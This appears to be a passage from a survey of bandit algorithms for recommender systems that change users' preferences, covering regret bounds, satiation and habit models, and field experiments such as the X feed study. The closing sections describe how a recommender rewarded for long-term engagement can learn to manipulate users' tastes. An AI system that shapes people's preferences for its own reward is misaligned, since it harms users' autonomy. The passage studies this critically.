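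Other researchers have simulated Thompson sampling with preferences that reinforce themselves, but without measuring regret. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a single user whose interest in an item rises with each click and falls with each recommendation they ignore. The user's interests became extreme faster under Thompson sampling than under an upper confidence bound algorithm, but more slowly than under a recommender that knew those interests. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, added random noise to the same kind of model and found that it did not stop the feedback loop, although occasionally resetting the user's interests limited it.

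There appears to be no published regret bound for Thompson sampling with hidden types and self-reinforcing arrivals. The standard version would probably fail for the same reason as upper confidence bounds. Suppose it keeps one Beta distribution per series and counts every zero as a failure. After k failures and no likes, cookery's distribution is Beta(1, k + 1), and a draw from it exceeds football's average of about 0.3 with probability 0.7^(k+1). The average wait for cookery's next showing is then about 50 visitors after 10 failures, about 1,800 after 20, and more than 60,000 after 30.

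Football gains fans throughout these waits, so there is again a positive probability that cookery never gets a like. Lock-out also needs far fewer failures than it does under the upper confidence bound algorithm, which was still showing cookery after 300 failures. In the example, the probability that cookery fails in all of its first ten showings is at least 0.75^10, or 5.6%.

A version given α and the starting values could avoid this by calculating each visitor's probability of preferring cookery. When hardly any visitors preferred cookery, a failure would then barely change cookery's distribution, so the distribution would stay wide and the algorithm would keep showing cookery. Whether such a version would achieve regret of order log² T is an open question.

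### Information, regret and objective

In Nadkarni and colleagues' urn model, where types are visible, both explore-then-commit and Thompson sampling can achieve logarithmic regret. The results for hidden types look much worse, but the two models differ in what the recommender knows, what it aims for and how regret is counted.

If the service in the example could see what each visitor preferred, it could ignore the zeros from people who would never like the series shown. The remaining reactions would give fair estimates, as they do in the visible-type urn, where the problem splits into two ordinary bandits. A series with few fans would stay uncertain until some of them arrived, so a run of bad luck could not make the service abandon it. Visible types would therefore prevent the linear regret of upper confidence bounds, but they would not reduce the lower bound from log² T to log T. The service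 would still need about log T football likes to rule out football as the better choice, and those likes would still attract people who earn it at most 0.3 of a like each instead of 0.5.

The extra logarithm depends on the definition of regret. Shah and colleagues count the likes that a service loses later because its exploration changed the audience, while one-step regret in the urn excludes these losses. If football has nine likes and cookery none, the next visitor will like football with probability 0.27 and cookery with probability 0.05. By a one-step measure of likes, showing football is the right decision, and a recommender that never showed cookery again would have no further regret. Its regret is linear only when compared with a service that showed cookery from the start.

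What the service has to learn depends on its objective. In the model of Shah and colleagues, a service that only wanted more cookery fans would have nothing to learn. It would show everybody cookery, whatever the reward means were, because only a like for football can add to football's tally. In the urn model of Nadkarni and colleagues, dislikes also change the population, so the best arm depends on the reward means even when the target is fixed. A service that wants likes has no fixed target, and has to learn which audience would give it the most likes while its recommendations are already changing the audience.

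## How do these algorithms fare when individual users tire, form habits or drift?

In the urn model of Nadkarni and colleagues, a recommendation can change the number of football fans, but every football fan likes the football series with the same probability. If the service instead has a single viewer, who may tire of a series, grow attached to it or gradually change taste, the recommendations change the reward means themselves.

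The argument that split the urn into two ordinary bandits assumed that each person's reactions were fixed in advance. That assumption no longer holds for one viewer whose tastes change, because the 50th reaction depends on the first 49 recommendations and even on their order. An average of past reactions, or a Beta distribution based on them, therefore mixes different states of the viewer.

In an ordinary bandit, the best policy always shows the same arm. A viewer who tires needs variety, so the recommender has to find a good sequence rather than a single best arm.

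### A trial that wears out the item it tests

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, study *satiation*, the fall in enjoyment that comes with repeated exposure. Each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Apart from random noise, the level after each step is

γ(s + 1) if the service has just shown the item, and γs if it has not,

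where γ is the fraction of satiation that carries over. The viewer's enjoyment of the item is b − λs, where b is the enjoyment when fresh and λ measures how much satiation matters.

Suppose that the cookery series has b = 1, γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, that the viewer's enjoyment of the football series is always 0.6, and that there is no noise. The service tests each series with ten showings in a row. This repetition tires the viewer of cookery, so its score falls from 1 on the first showing to 0.84 on the second, 0.71 on the third and 0.31 on the tenth. Cookery's average is 0.56, so the service commits to football. But if the service showed cookery at every fourth step, with football in between, cookery would score about 0.86 each time.

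A shorter trial leads to a bigger mistake. After three showings of each series, cookery has an average of 0.85, so the service commits to it, and the viewer's enjoyment soon falls to 0.2. No trial length would help, because either commitment is worse than a mixture. These are the totals for 1,000 steps, calculated from the model:

| Policy | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Three showings of each series, then cookery | 206 |
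| Ten showings of each series, then football | 600 |
| Always the series the viewer would enjoy more right now | 623 |
| Cookery at every fourth step, otherwise football | 666 |

The greedy policy in the third row is given all the parameters but is still suboptimal. It returns to cookery as soon as cookery is slightly better than football, instead of letting the viewer recover further. In the long run, it shows cookery every second step. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal if all items have the same parameters, in which case it shows them in rotation.

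Ordinary Thompson sampling would probably do no better than showing only football. Suppose the scores are probabilities of a like. If the service picks cookery at random half the time, cookery's average falls to 0.6, the same as football's. By a rough calculation, the algorithm would settle near this point, because cookery would look worse than football if shown more often and better if shown less often. Its total would be about 600.

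### Learning how quickly the viewer tires

Liu and colleagues' Explore-Estimate-Plan algorithm shows each item many times in a row, estimates the item's parameters from the decline in enjoyment, and then plans a sequence.

Without noise, three showings of cookery would be enough to find γ and λ. The score falls by 0.16 and then by another 0.128. Dividing the second fall by the first gives γ = 0.8, and the first fall equals λγ, so λ = 0.2. With noise, the algorithm fits a line to a longer series of scores, and the error after n showings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

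The exploration phase lasts about T^(2/3) steps, or 100 steps for a horizon of 1,000. Fifty cookery showings in a row give the viewer a total enjoyment of 14, but the fatigue wears off during the 50 football showings that follow. If the algorithm then shows cookery at every fourth step, the total is about 643, ignoring estimation errors. That is 43 more than with the ten-showing trial, even though the exploration phase is five times as long.

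Finding the best sequence for the whole horizon quickly becomes impractical, so the algorithm plans w steps at a time. In a test with five items and 30 steps, Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the full plan. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took less than two seconds and gave a similar total reward.

Liu and colleagues measure performance by *w-step lookahead regret*. Every w steps, this compares the learner's next w recommendations with the best sequence of that length, starting from the viewer's current state. Setting w to 1 gives one-step regret, and setting it to T compares the learner's whole sequence with the best one. For w up to T^(2/3) and K items, the regret of Explore-Estimate-Plan is at most of order √K·T^(2/3)·log T. Liu and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could do better. Explore-Estimate-Plan has to explore in a separate phase because its estimates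 rely on evenly spaced showings.

### A hidden state that affects every item

In the satiation model, tiring of cookery does not affect the viewer's enjoyment of football. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, study a state that affects all items at once, which we can think of as the viewer's goodwill towards the service. Goodwill, q, lies between 0 and 1, and the service never observes it. Each item has an appeal r and an end state h, the level that goodwill would approach if the service showed nothing else. The viewer likes the item with probability rq, and goodwill then changes to

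(1 − ρ)q + ρh,

where ρ is the speed of change.

Suppose a sensational clip has an appeal of 0.9 and an end state of 0.2, while a documentary has an appeal of 0.6 and an end state of 0.9. Goodwill starts at 1 and ρ is 0.01. If the service shows the clip ten times and then the documentary ten times, it can expect likes for about 87% of the clip showings and 55% of the documentary showings. It would usually commit to the clip, and the rate of likes would eventually fall to 18%. If it had committed to the documentary, the rate would have stayed close to 54%. The trial ends before the harm from the clip becomes visible, whereas in the cookery example a trial of the same length tired the viewer enough to hide a good item.

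Khosravi and colleagues use a form of policy regret, with the best sequence of items as the benchmark. They show that standard algorithms, which aim to match the best single item, can have linear regret by this measure. Their own algorithms depend on the speed of change, of which the service needs at least a rough idea:

| Speed of change ρ | Method | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/T | Use a standard algorithm that tolerates changing rewards | From √(KT) for the slowest change up to nearly T |
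| Intermediate | Estimate each item's r and h, then compute the best sequence | K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), times a factor that grows as ρ shrinks |
| Close to 1 | Treat pairs of items as arms | K√T |

At intermediate speeds, the service has to separate an item's appeal from the viewer's goodwill, so it repeatedly shows the item with the highest end state until goodwill recovers, then shows the item it wants to test. If ρ is 1, goodwill depends only on the previous item, and the best sequence never needs to alternate between more than two items.

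These guarantees give no useful bound for some slow rates of change. With two items and 1,000 steps, the bound for intermediate speeds exceeds 1,000 if ρ is below about 0.19, ignoring constants. The method for slow change has a useful bound only if ρ is below about 0.001. The example, with ρ = 0.01, falls between these thresholds. Its goodwill changes too slowly for the service to measure the effects quickly, but fast enough for a bad commitment to do serious damage.

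### Tastes that move towards what the viewer likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a viewer whose reactions reinforce their tastes. They represent the viewer's taste, p, and each item, q, as arrows of length 1 in a space whose dimensions might be genres. The *affinity* between the two is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the viewer sees an item, their taste becomes

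p + η × affinity × q,

rescaled to length 1. The step size η may be constant or shrink over time. As in the polarization model of Hązła and colleagues, viewers move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

This makes it easy to get high ratings, because the service can pick any item the viewer likes even slightly and keep showing it. With η = 0.1, a viewer's affinity for an item rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after 32 showings. If the service knows such an item in advance, its total regret never exceeds a constant, even when measured against a perfect affinity of 1 at every step.

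If the service doesn't know what the viewer likes, it can use explore-then-commit. It takes two items, one that the viewer likes and one that the viewer dislikes, and shows one of them repeatedly. It then adds up the noisy ratings, keeps the item if the sum is positive and switches to the other if it is negative. The length of the trial and the regret are both of order log T. In this model, exploration makes the evidence clearer because repetition strengthens the viewer's initial reaction. Dean and Morgenstern's conference poster gives a version with two exactly opposite items, in which a viewer who dislikes the tested item moves towards the one that the service will choose next.

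Committing to one item also makes the viewer's taste converge to that item. Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a second aim, keeping tastes stationary, and measure the affinity between the viewer's current and initial tastes. By this measure, committing to one item has linear regret unless it matches the initial taste exactly. If the closest available item is 20 degrees from the initial taste, regret eventually grows by about 0.06 at every step.

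The proposed solution is to choose items at random. If two items lie 20 degrees either side of the viewer's initial taste, the service can show each half the time so that their pulls cancel on average. In general, the service chooses the probabilities by solving an optimisation problem. If η shrinks like 1/t, regret is of order log T. If η is constant, the viewer's taste keeps fluctuating.

The guarantee covers only viewers who are very hard to influence. In the 20-degree example with 1,000 steps, if the theorem's unspecified constant equals its stated upper limit, η has to start at around one ten-millionth. Such a viewer's taste would hardly change whatever the service showed. The method also needs the viewer's initial taste, which the service has to work out from ratings while that taste is changing. Since the service knows the update rule, it can do this if the items it shows cover every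 dimension of taste.

### Habits and menus

In these three models, the viewer sees one item at a time. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) instead studies a service that shows a menu of k items out of n, from which the viewer picks one. The viewer's memory records how often they have picked each item, with older choices counting for less. Each item's score can depend on the whole memory, and the viewer picks items from the menu with probabilities proportional to their scores. The service knows how memory fades but not how memory determines the scores. Each pick earns the service a reward that depends on the item and may change over time.

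The service can't make the viewer choose the most profitable item every time. For example, if all items always had the same score and each menu held two items, the viewer would pick any given item at most half the time. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of choices from a target set, and the regret depends on how demanding that set is.

The more cautious target set contains only mixtures that the service could produce immediately, whatever the viewer remembered. Its algorithm regularly pauses to re-estimate the scores, then designs menus that produce the chosen mixture. If memory covers roughly the last T^c choices, with c at most 1, and scores change smoothly with memory, regret is of order T^(1−c/4), up to logarithmic factors. For a viewer who never forgets, this is T^(3/4).

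If the viewer forms habits, so that an item's score rises roughly in line with its share of memory, the service can aim for almost any mixture of items. The algorithm gradually steers the viewer's habits towards a high-reward mixture. Its regret is lowest, at order T^(3/4), when memory covers about √T choices. If the viewer never forgets, linear regret is unavoidable for this larger target set, because rewards may change when it is too late to form new habits. The growing urn has the same weakness.

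Without an assumption like this about habits, the problem can be too hard even for a service that knows exactly how memory determines the scores. Agarwal and Brown prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the reward of the best mixture the service could sustain. In their proof, they build a well-known hard problem into the viewer's preferences, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. The profitable item scores high only when the viewer's memory encodes a large set of this kind.

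Short memories can also make learning impossible. Agarwal and Brown construct viewers whose memory in effect records only their most recent choices, on the order of log n of them, where n is the number of items. For each possible record, a different set of companion items in the menu makes the profitable item most attractive. There are so many possible records that the service keeps encountering new ones, and every algorithm has linear regret for horizons up to the order of n^(log n). With 100 items, n^(log n) is about 1.6 billion. This holds even for the cautious target set with fixed rewards.

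### Where Thompson sampling has guarantees

None of these four papers gives a regret bound for Thompson sampling. The nearest results come from two models in which rewards change but the recommender has less influence.

Maniu, Ioannidis and Cautis (2020), in *Bandits Under the Influence*, consider users who influence one another. At each step, a user's interests are a weighted average of their own fixed starting interests and their contacts' latest interests. The service knows the weights but not the starting interests, so it keeps a probability distribution over the starting interests. At each step it can draw a sample from this distribution, calculate the current interests that sample implies, and recommend the best item for each user. Averaged over the possible starting interests, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The printed theorem has an extra factor of T, which the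 proof does not support.

Recommendations in this model reveal users' interests without changing them. The service therefore cannot harm its future audience, and regret is the same whether we compare single decisions or whole histories.

Maniu and colleagues also show that ignoring change can increase regret. In a simulation with 100 items and 100 steps, Thompson sampling had a regret of 69 when it tracked how interests were evolving and 281 when it assumed they had already settled. Its ranking against other methods varied with the size of the catalogue. With only ten items, its regret was 212, compared with 29 for a method that never explored.

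In *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019), a recommendation affects later rewards because each item's reward is an unknown function of the time since the service last showed it. Someone who has just bought a television, for example, has no use for another until the old one wears out. Every d steps, the algorithm draws a random reward function for each item from its current distribution, finds the best sequence of d items for those functions, and shows that sequence.

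Pike-Burke and Grünewälder measure regret against the best d-step sequence from the current state. If each sequence shows an item at most once and the recovery curves are smooth, average regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. This is lower than the T^(2/3) of Explore-Estimate-Plan, but that algorithm addresses the satiation model, which is harder because fatigue accumulates. In the recovery model, ten showings in a row leave an item in the same state as one, and a long enough break restores it completely. The recommender can temporarily make an item less appealing, but it can't change the viewer's underlying preference between items.

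### A learner that ignores its own influence

In *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests*, Meshram, Manjunath and Karamchandani (2018) studied a service that treats users' interests as fixed while its recommendations are changing them. The service suggests websites until the user accepts one, then receives that website's payment minus a cost that grows with the number of suggestions. After each session, it slightly adjusts the probability of suggesting each site in the direction that seems more profitable. The adjustments shrink over time, as in the Robbins–Monro procedure.

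The user's interests also change after each session. Repeated exposure to a topic can lower interest in it, which resembles satiation, or raise it, which resembles habit. In one simulation where exposure raised interest, the user started with equal interest in four topics but had a strong underlying leaning towards one of them. The best-paying website mostly covered that topic. The service, whose only objective was profit, ended up suggesting this site 96% of the time, which raised the user's interest in the topic from 25% to 98%.

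Meshram and colleagues study where the service's strategy and user interests settle, depending on which changes faster. In their simulation, when interests changed more slowly than the strategy, interest in the topic stayed below 90% and the service earned less. They give no regret bound, so their results do not show how much the service loses by ignoring its influence on interests.

### One change can be enough

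Ordinary algorithms can fail even if rewards change only once and the recommender doesn't cause the change. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) measure the regret of several algorithms against the best arm at each step. They defeat explore-then-commit by making one arm perfect during the trial and worthless afterwards, while another arm does the reverse. With two arms, 10,000 steps and a trial of 100 showings per arm, regret is 9,900.

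Continued exploration does not solve the problem. An ε-greedy algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least T/8, however often it explores, because new reactions have to outweigh all the old ones. Upper confidence bound algorithms can also have linear regret. Mendelson and Tadmor do not analyse Thompson sampling, but its standard version also gives old reactions as much weight as new ones. If an item has 900 likes from 1,000 showings and the viewer then stops liking it altogether, the service has to show it another 800 times before its average falls to 0.5.

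An algorithm can instead use only a window of its most recent observations. With a short window, it must keep relearning which arm is better, while a long one makes it slow to notice a change. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a standard upper confidence bound algorithm with such a window has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), whatever the window's length. EXP3.S achieves order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if there is at most one change.

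In these examples, the change has to come at an unlucky moment. But when the recommender influences the viewer, committing to an option can itself cause the change, as with the sensational clip.

### Users who push back

Users may also deliberately limit how far a service influences them. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's single-user model, users who click less whenever their opinion has moved too far can keep the long-run change within a limit they choose, without giving up the platform.

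A social network makes this harder. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models each user's opinion as depending on their original opinion, their contacts' opinions and, if they click, the recommendation. A reactive user's probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor each time their opinion is too far from the original. If the recommendation and the contacts' opinions are both far enough from the user's original opinion, that probability falls to zero. The recommendation then affects the user only through contacts who keep clicking.

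Suppose that everyone's original opinion is 0, the service always recommends 1, and the three influences have equal weight. Contacts who always click and listen only to one another end up at 0.5. A reactive user who listens only to these contacts and stops clicking ends up at 0.25, compared with 0 in the single-user model. If the user tolerates a change of at most 0.2, even giving up clicking completely will not keep them within that limit.

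Such users would also mislead a learning algorithm. The more a recommendation changes their opinion, the less they click on it, so the algorithm would record it as unpopular. Explore-then-commit would not detect the drop in clicks if users became wary only after the trial. Thompson sampling would eventually detect it, but could not distinguish between users who were bored, disliked the item or were resisting its influence.

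## Do real users' preferences respond to recommendations as the models assume?

The urn models and the models of individual viewers make claims about people that experiments can check. Four of them matter most for preference shaping:

- Liking an item draws people towards it.
- Disliking an item draws people towards the alternative.
- Each reaction moves preferences equally far, or less far as feedback accumulates.
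- The probability that a given type of user likes a given item stays fixed.

### The same comics in a different order

Ordinary bandit algorithms assume fixed reward means, and the urn assumes them within each type. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested the assumption on people. They paid US crowdworkers to read 50 comic strips, ten from each of five series, in less than half an hour and to rate each strip from 1 to 9. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another group of 38 saw all ten strips from one series before starting the next. If each series had a fixed mean, both groups would give it the same average rating, apart from chance.

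The table shows how much higher the average ratings were in rotation than in blocks:

| Series | All readers | Daily comics readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

Across all readers, Liu and colleagues report significant differences for the two political series and the family series, using a 10% threshold corrected for testing five series. With a 5% threshold and the same correction, only the two political series would remain significant. The published confidence interval for the liberal series, 0.30 to 0.84, also looks too narrow, because it was calculated as if each reader's ten ratings came from ten different people. Based on the variation in readers' total scores, an interval that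 allowed for this would run from roughly 0.1 to 1.0, and the intervals for the other series would probably include zero.

The evidence is stronger for people who read comics less than daily. Their preference for rotation was larger, and the gap between the two orders widened as they read on. That widening would not be explained by one group happening to rate more generously. Daily readers seemed to prefer blocks, but there were only 33 of them. The same people rated all five series, so a few generous raters in one group could have produced the whole pattern.

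These results are evidence against treating one person's ratings as draws from a fixed distribution, but they do not refute the urn model. In that model, someone whose taste changes becomes a user of another type, so the average rating of a series can change while each type's reward means stay fixed. To test whether those means stay fixed, an experiment would have to identify the types first and then follow each type's reactions over time.

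The experiment also tested how well both learning algorithms collected high ratings. Explore-then-commit committed to one series after trying only six strips, and its 39 readers gave an average total of 324 points out of 450. Thompson sampling's 44 readers gave an average of 312, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also used a weak version of Thompson sampling, which drew a single imaginary rating for each series and picked the series with the highest, whereas the standard algorithm compares plausible mean ratings. Individual ratings vary a lot, so this version would keep choosing worse series however much it had learned.

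### Ratings that follow the number on display

People's ratings also depend on the ratings a recommender predicts for them. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode, and most saw an invented prediction of how they would rate it. The average rating was 2.8 out of 5 among people who saw a prediction of 1.5 before the episode, 3.5 among those who saw 4.5, and 3.2 among those who saw no prediction. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers described the system as an early test version.

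In the second experiment, with 197 people, the researchers raised or lowered a working recommender's predictions by 1.5 points. Measured against the original predictions, the two groups' ratings differed by about half a point. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each extra point in the displayed prediction raised their ratings by about 0.35 points.

These experiments show that a recommender can change what people report without necessarily changing what they enjoy. In the sitcom experiment, a prediction shown after the episode, too late to affect the experience of watching, had as much effect as one shown before it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the effect distorts self-reported ratings and so gives the system an inaccurate view of users' preferences. According to *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a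 numbers game* (2020), the bias is strongest when people see a precise number and considerably weaker when they see stars or thumbs without one.

A learning algorithm that displays its own estimates would therefore correct its mistakes more slowly. Suppose a service shows everybody an item's average rating so far, and each new rating moves 0.35 points towards that average for every point of error in it. If the first rating is one point too high, that error still adds about 0.06 points to the average after 100 ratings, compared with 0.01 without anchoring. This calculation uses the laboratory figure of 0.35, which may not hold for a public average.

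### Switching a feed on and off

Larger experiments have tested whether a feed changes attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited US users of the social network X in 2023 and randomly assigned them to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed. Among these, people who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative opinions on policy and current events than those who did not. For example, 25% of the switchers considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of the others. On an index of all such questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

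In the same experiment, switching to the algorithm did not affect which party people supported or their *affective polarization*, the difference between how warmly they feel towards the two parties. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off did not reverse the effect on opinions. The estimated change was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12.

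Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists and more conservative content. New users of the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

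Gauthier and colleagues report that a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had also found no detectable effect on political attitudes from switching to a chronological feed. Participants saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in filter bubbles.

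*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X in which a language model identified posts expressing hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and software in the user's browser moved those posts up or down the feed. This altered affective polarization, possibly because the reranking targeted the kind of content suspected of causing polarization, whereas a chronological feed changes everything at once.

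### Changed behaviour without changed preferences

People may use a service differently because their tastes have changed or because the service now serves their existing tastes better. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report an example from a short-video platform. To discourage late-night use, the platform promoted clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. In a randomised comparison, late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Engagement remained higher for several weeks after the campaign.

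Luo and colleagues think that the campaign revealed an existing preference, whereas in a model like the urn this would be a shift in preferences. The algorithm had rarely shown some users videos about celebrities, so it had little evidence that those users would like them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the algorithm went on recommending related videos. A bandit algorithm has the same problem when it abandons a good arm too early, and the campaign worked as an accidental period of exploration.

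Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by showing everybody the same selection of videos after the campaign. If only the algorithm had changed, both groups would make the same choices. On the platform, however, the two groups continued to see different feeds because the algorithm had already learned from the campaign.

Even a very large experiment can measure precisely what people play without showing whether their preferences changed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a 60-day experiment on 8.6 million subscribers in which Netflix withheld improvements to its recommender from a control group. For *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix made categories such as films or unscripted shows more prominent for about a million users each, for five weeks. A subscriber who is shown films more prominently may play more of them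 simply because they are easier to find.

A null result can be equally ambiguous. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a trial on a platform for short-term jobs. The trial shifted recommendations towards active job listings, but after a month the platform had not detectably filled more of those jobs. In a simulation of the same change, recommendations responded quickly, but the number of filled jobs was still rising after 200 rounds, so a month may have been too short. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists short observation periods among the main weaknesses of online experiments, while simulations can run for longer but depend on their assumptions.

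### Likes, dislikes and fading influence

The X experiment gives some support to the assumption that people move towards what they like. Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to conservative posts, accounted for most of the shift in opinion. The support is indirect because Gauthier and colleagues varied the whole feed and did not compare the effects of posts a person liked with the effects of posts they disliked.

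The algorithm also raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw, from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet their views hardly changed. If they disliked most of those posts, their views should have moved away from conservative opinions under the growing urn, where every dislike counts for the other side, and stayed the same under the fixed urn. This is only a hint that dislikes may have less effect than in the growing urn, because the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. None of the experiments isolates what happens when someone dislikes their own favourite, the reaction that makes disappointing people worthwhile in both urns.

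It is also unclear whether influence fades. Nadkarni and colleagues base their decreasing-influence model on the diminishing returns of advertising, but constant influence can produce diminishing returns too. In the fixed urn with the matrix (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6), the expected gain per visitor when the type 1 share is 70% is only a third of what it is at 50%, because fewer football fans are left to convert. Reversing the policy after a long time would be a better test, because only the fixed urn would still respond quickly.

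Switching off X's algorithm came close to such a test, and opinions did not move back within seven weeks. That looks more like the growing urn. However, the accounts people followed could also explain this, and neither urn represents them. If those accounts are the cause, people's opinions could still be easy to change, but the service would have to change whom they follow as well as the feed.

### Estimating a shift before deployment

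Experiments like these measure influence only after people have been exposed to it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate this influence before a service introduces a new recommender. They describe a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x. The item's value to the user is the dot product u·x, which is large when the item has the qualities the user likes. The user chooses each recommended item with a probability proportional to e^(βu·x), where β sets how consistently they choose what they prefer.

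The service cannot observe u, so it trains a neural network on records of past recommendations and choices:

1. The network reads a user's history and estimates their current preferences.
2. The choice formula turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices that people actually made.
4. To test a new recommender, the service simulates a list from it and the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats the process.

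Step 4 forecasts how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The forecast is more reliable if the records come from many different recommenders.

The service then needs a standard for judging the forecast. Carroll and colleagues choose some preference changes that they trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender.

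They measure departures by value. Suppose a viewer now gets a value of 8 from a set of thrillers but would have got only 2 from them with their original tastes. The departure from the original tastes is 6. To penalise such departures, they train the recommender to maximise the sum of its recommendations' values under three sets of tastes: users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

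They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. In the table, a short-sighted recommender considers only the next choice and a long-term one considers the whole sequence:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
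| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender satisfied users best, but only after changing their preferences so much that they would have found its recommendations worthless at the start. The penalty prevented most of this change but reduced engagement by about 30%.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network instead, its estimates still ranked recommenders with a penalty above those without one. But it overestimated the worst recommender's total, giving 7.2 instead of the correct 3.4. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would benefit the recommender, which may not be true of every real service.

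The choice of which preference shifts to treat as safe matters as much as the forecast. In either urn with the matrix (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6), random recommendations would eventually raise the share of cookery fans from 50% to 71%, while the optimal rule would raise it to 86%. A service that treated the shift under random recommendations as safe would question only the rise from 71% to 86%. If it treated only the original preferences as safe, it would question the whole rise from 50%.

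### Should a recommender shape preferences on purpose?

One argument for deliberately shaping preferences is that every recommender influences its users anyway. Carroll and colleagues point out that designers who choose an algorithm also choose how to influence people, even if they haven't thought about it. On this view, it is better to predict the influence and take responsibility for it. Nadkarni and colleagues go further and make influence the objective, citing advertising as a precedent.

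The argument against deliberate shaping is that it gives recommenders an incentive to manipulate users. A system rewarded for long-term engagement benefits when users develop tastes that are easier to satisfy, for example because more content matches those tastes. It can therefore learn to manipulate people even if nobody intended it to, as the long-term recommender did in the simulation. A system rewarded for changing preferences has a more direct incentive, which in the urn model can mean showing people things they dislike.

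Carroll and colleagues accept that influence is unavoidable and that incentives can lead to manipulation. The disagreement is about what unavoidable influence justifies. It is a good reason to measure how a recommender affects people, but it does not justify pushing them as far as possible in a direction somebody else chose. Advertising is also an imperfect precedent, because people can usually recognise an advert as an attempt to persuade them but may take a recommendation as advice about what they would enjoy.

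However, removing the incentive would not be enough to prevent harm. In the simulation, the short-sighted recommender had no incentive to plan changes in users' tastes, but it still pushed them in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The X experiment has since shown that a real feed can shift political opinions, but not that the algorithm was rewarded for doing so.

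A service could allow some shaping of preferences within limits, such as this penalty or the cap on total change proposed in *Constructive Alignment*. These limits are easiest to apply when the system is rewarded mainly for something other than changing preferences, such as helping people find films they enjoy. The recommender in *Influencing Bandits* is rewarded only for shifting preferences, so a penalty strong enough to keep the population near its original preferences would prevent it from doing what it is rewarded for.
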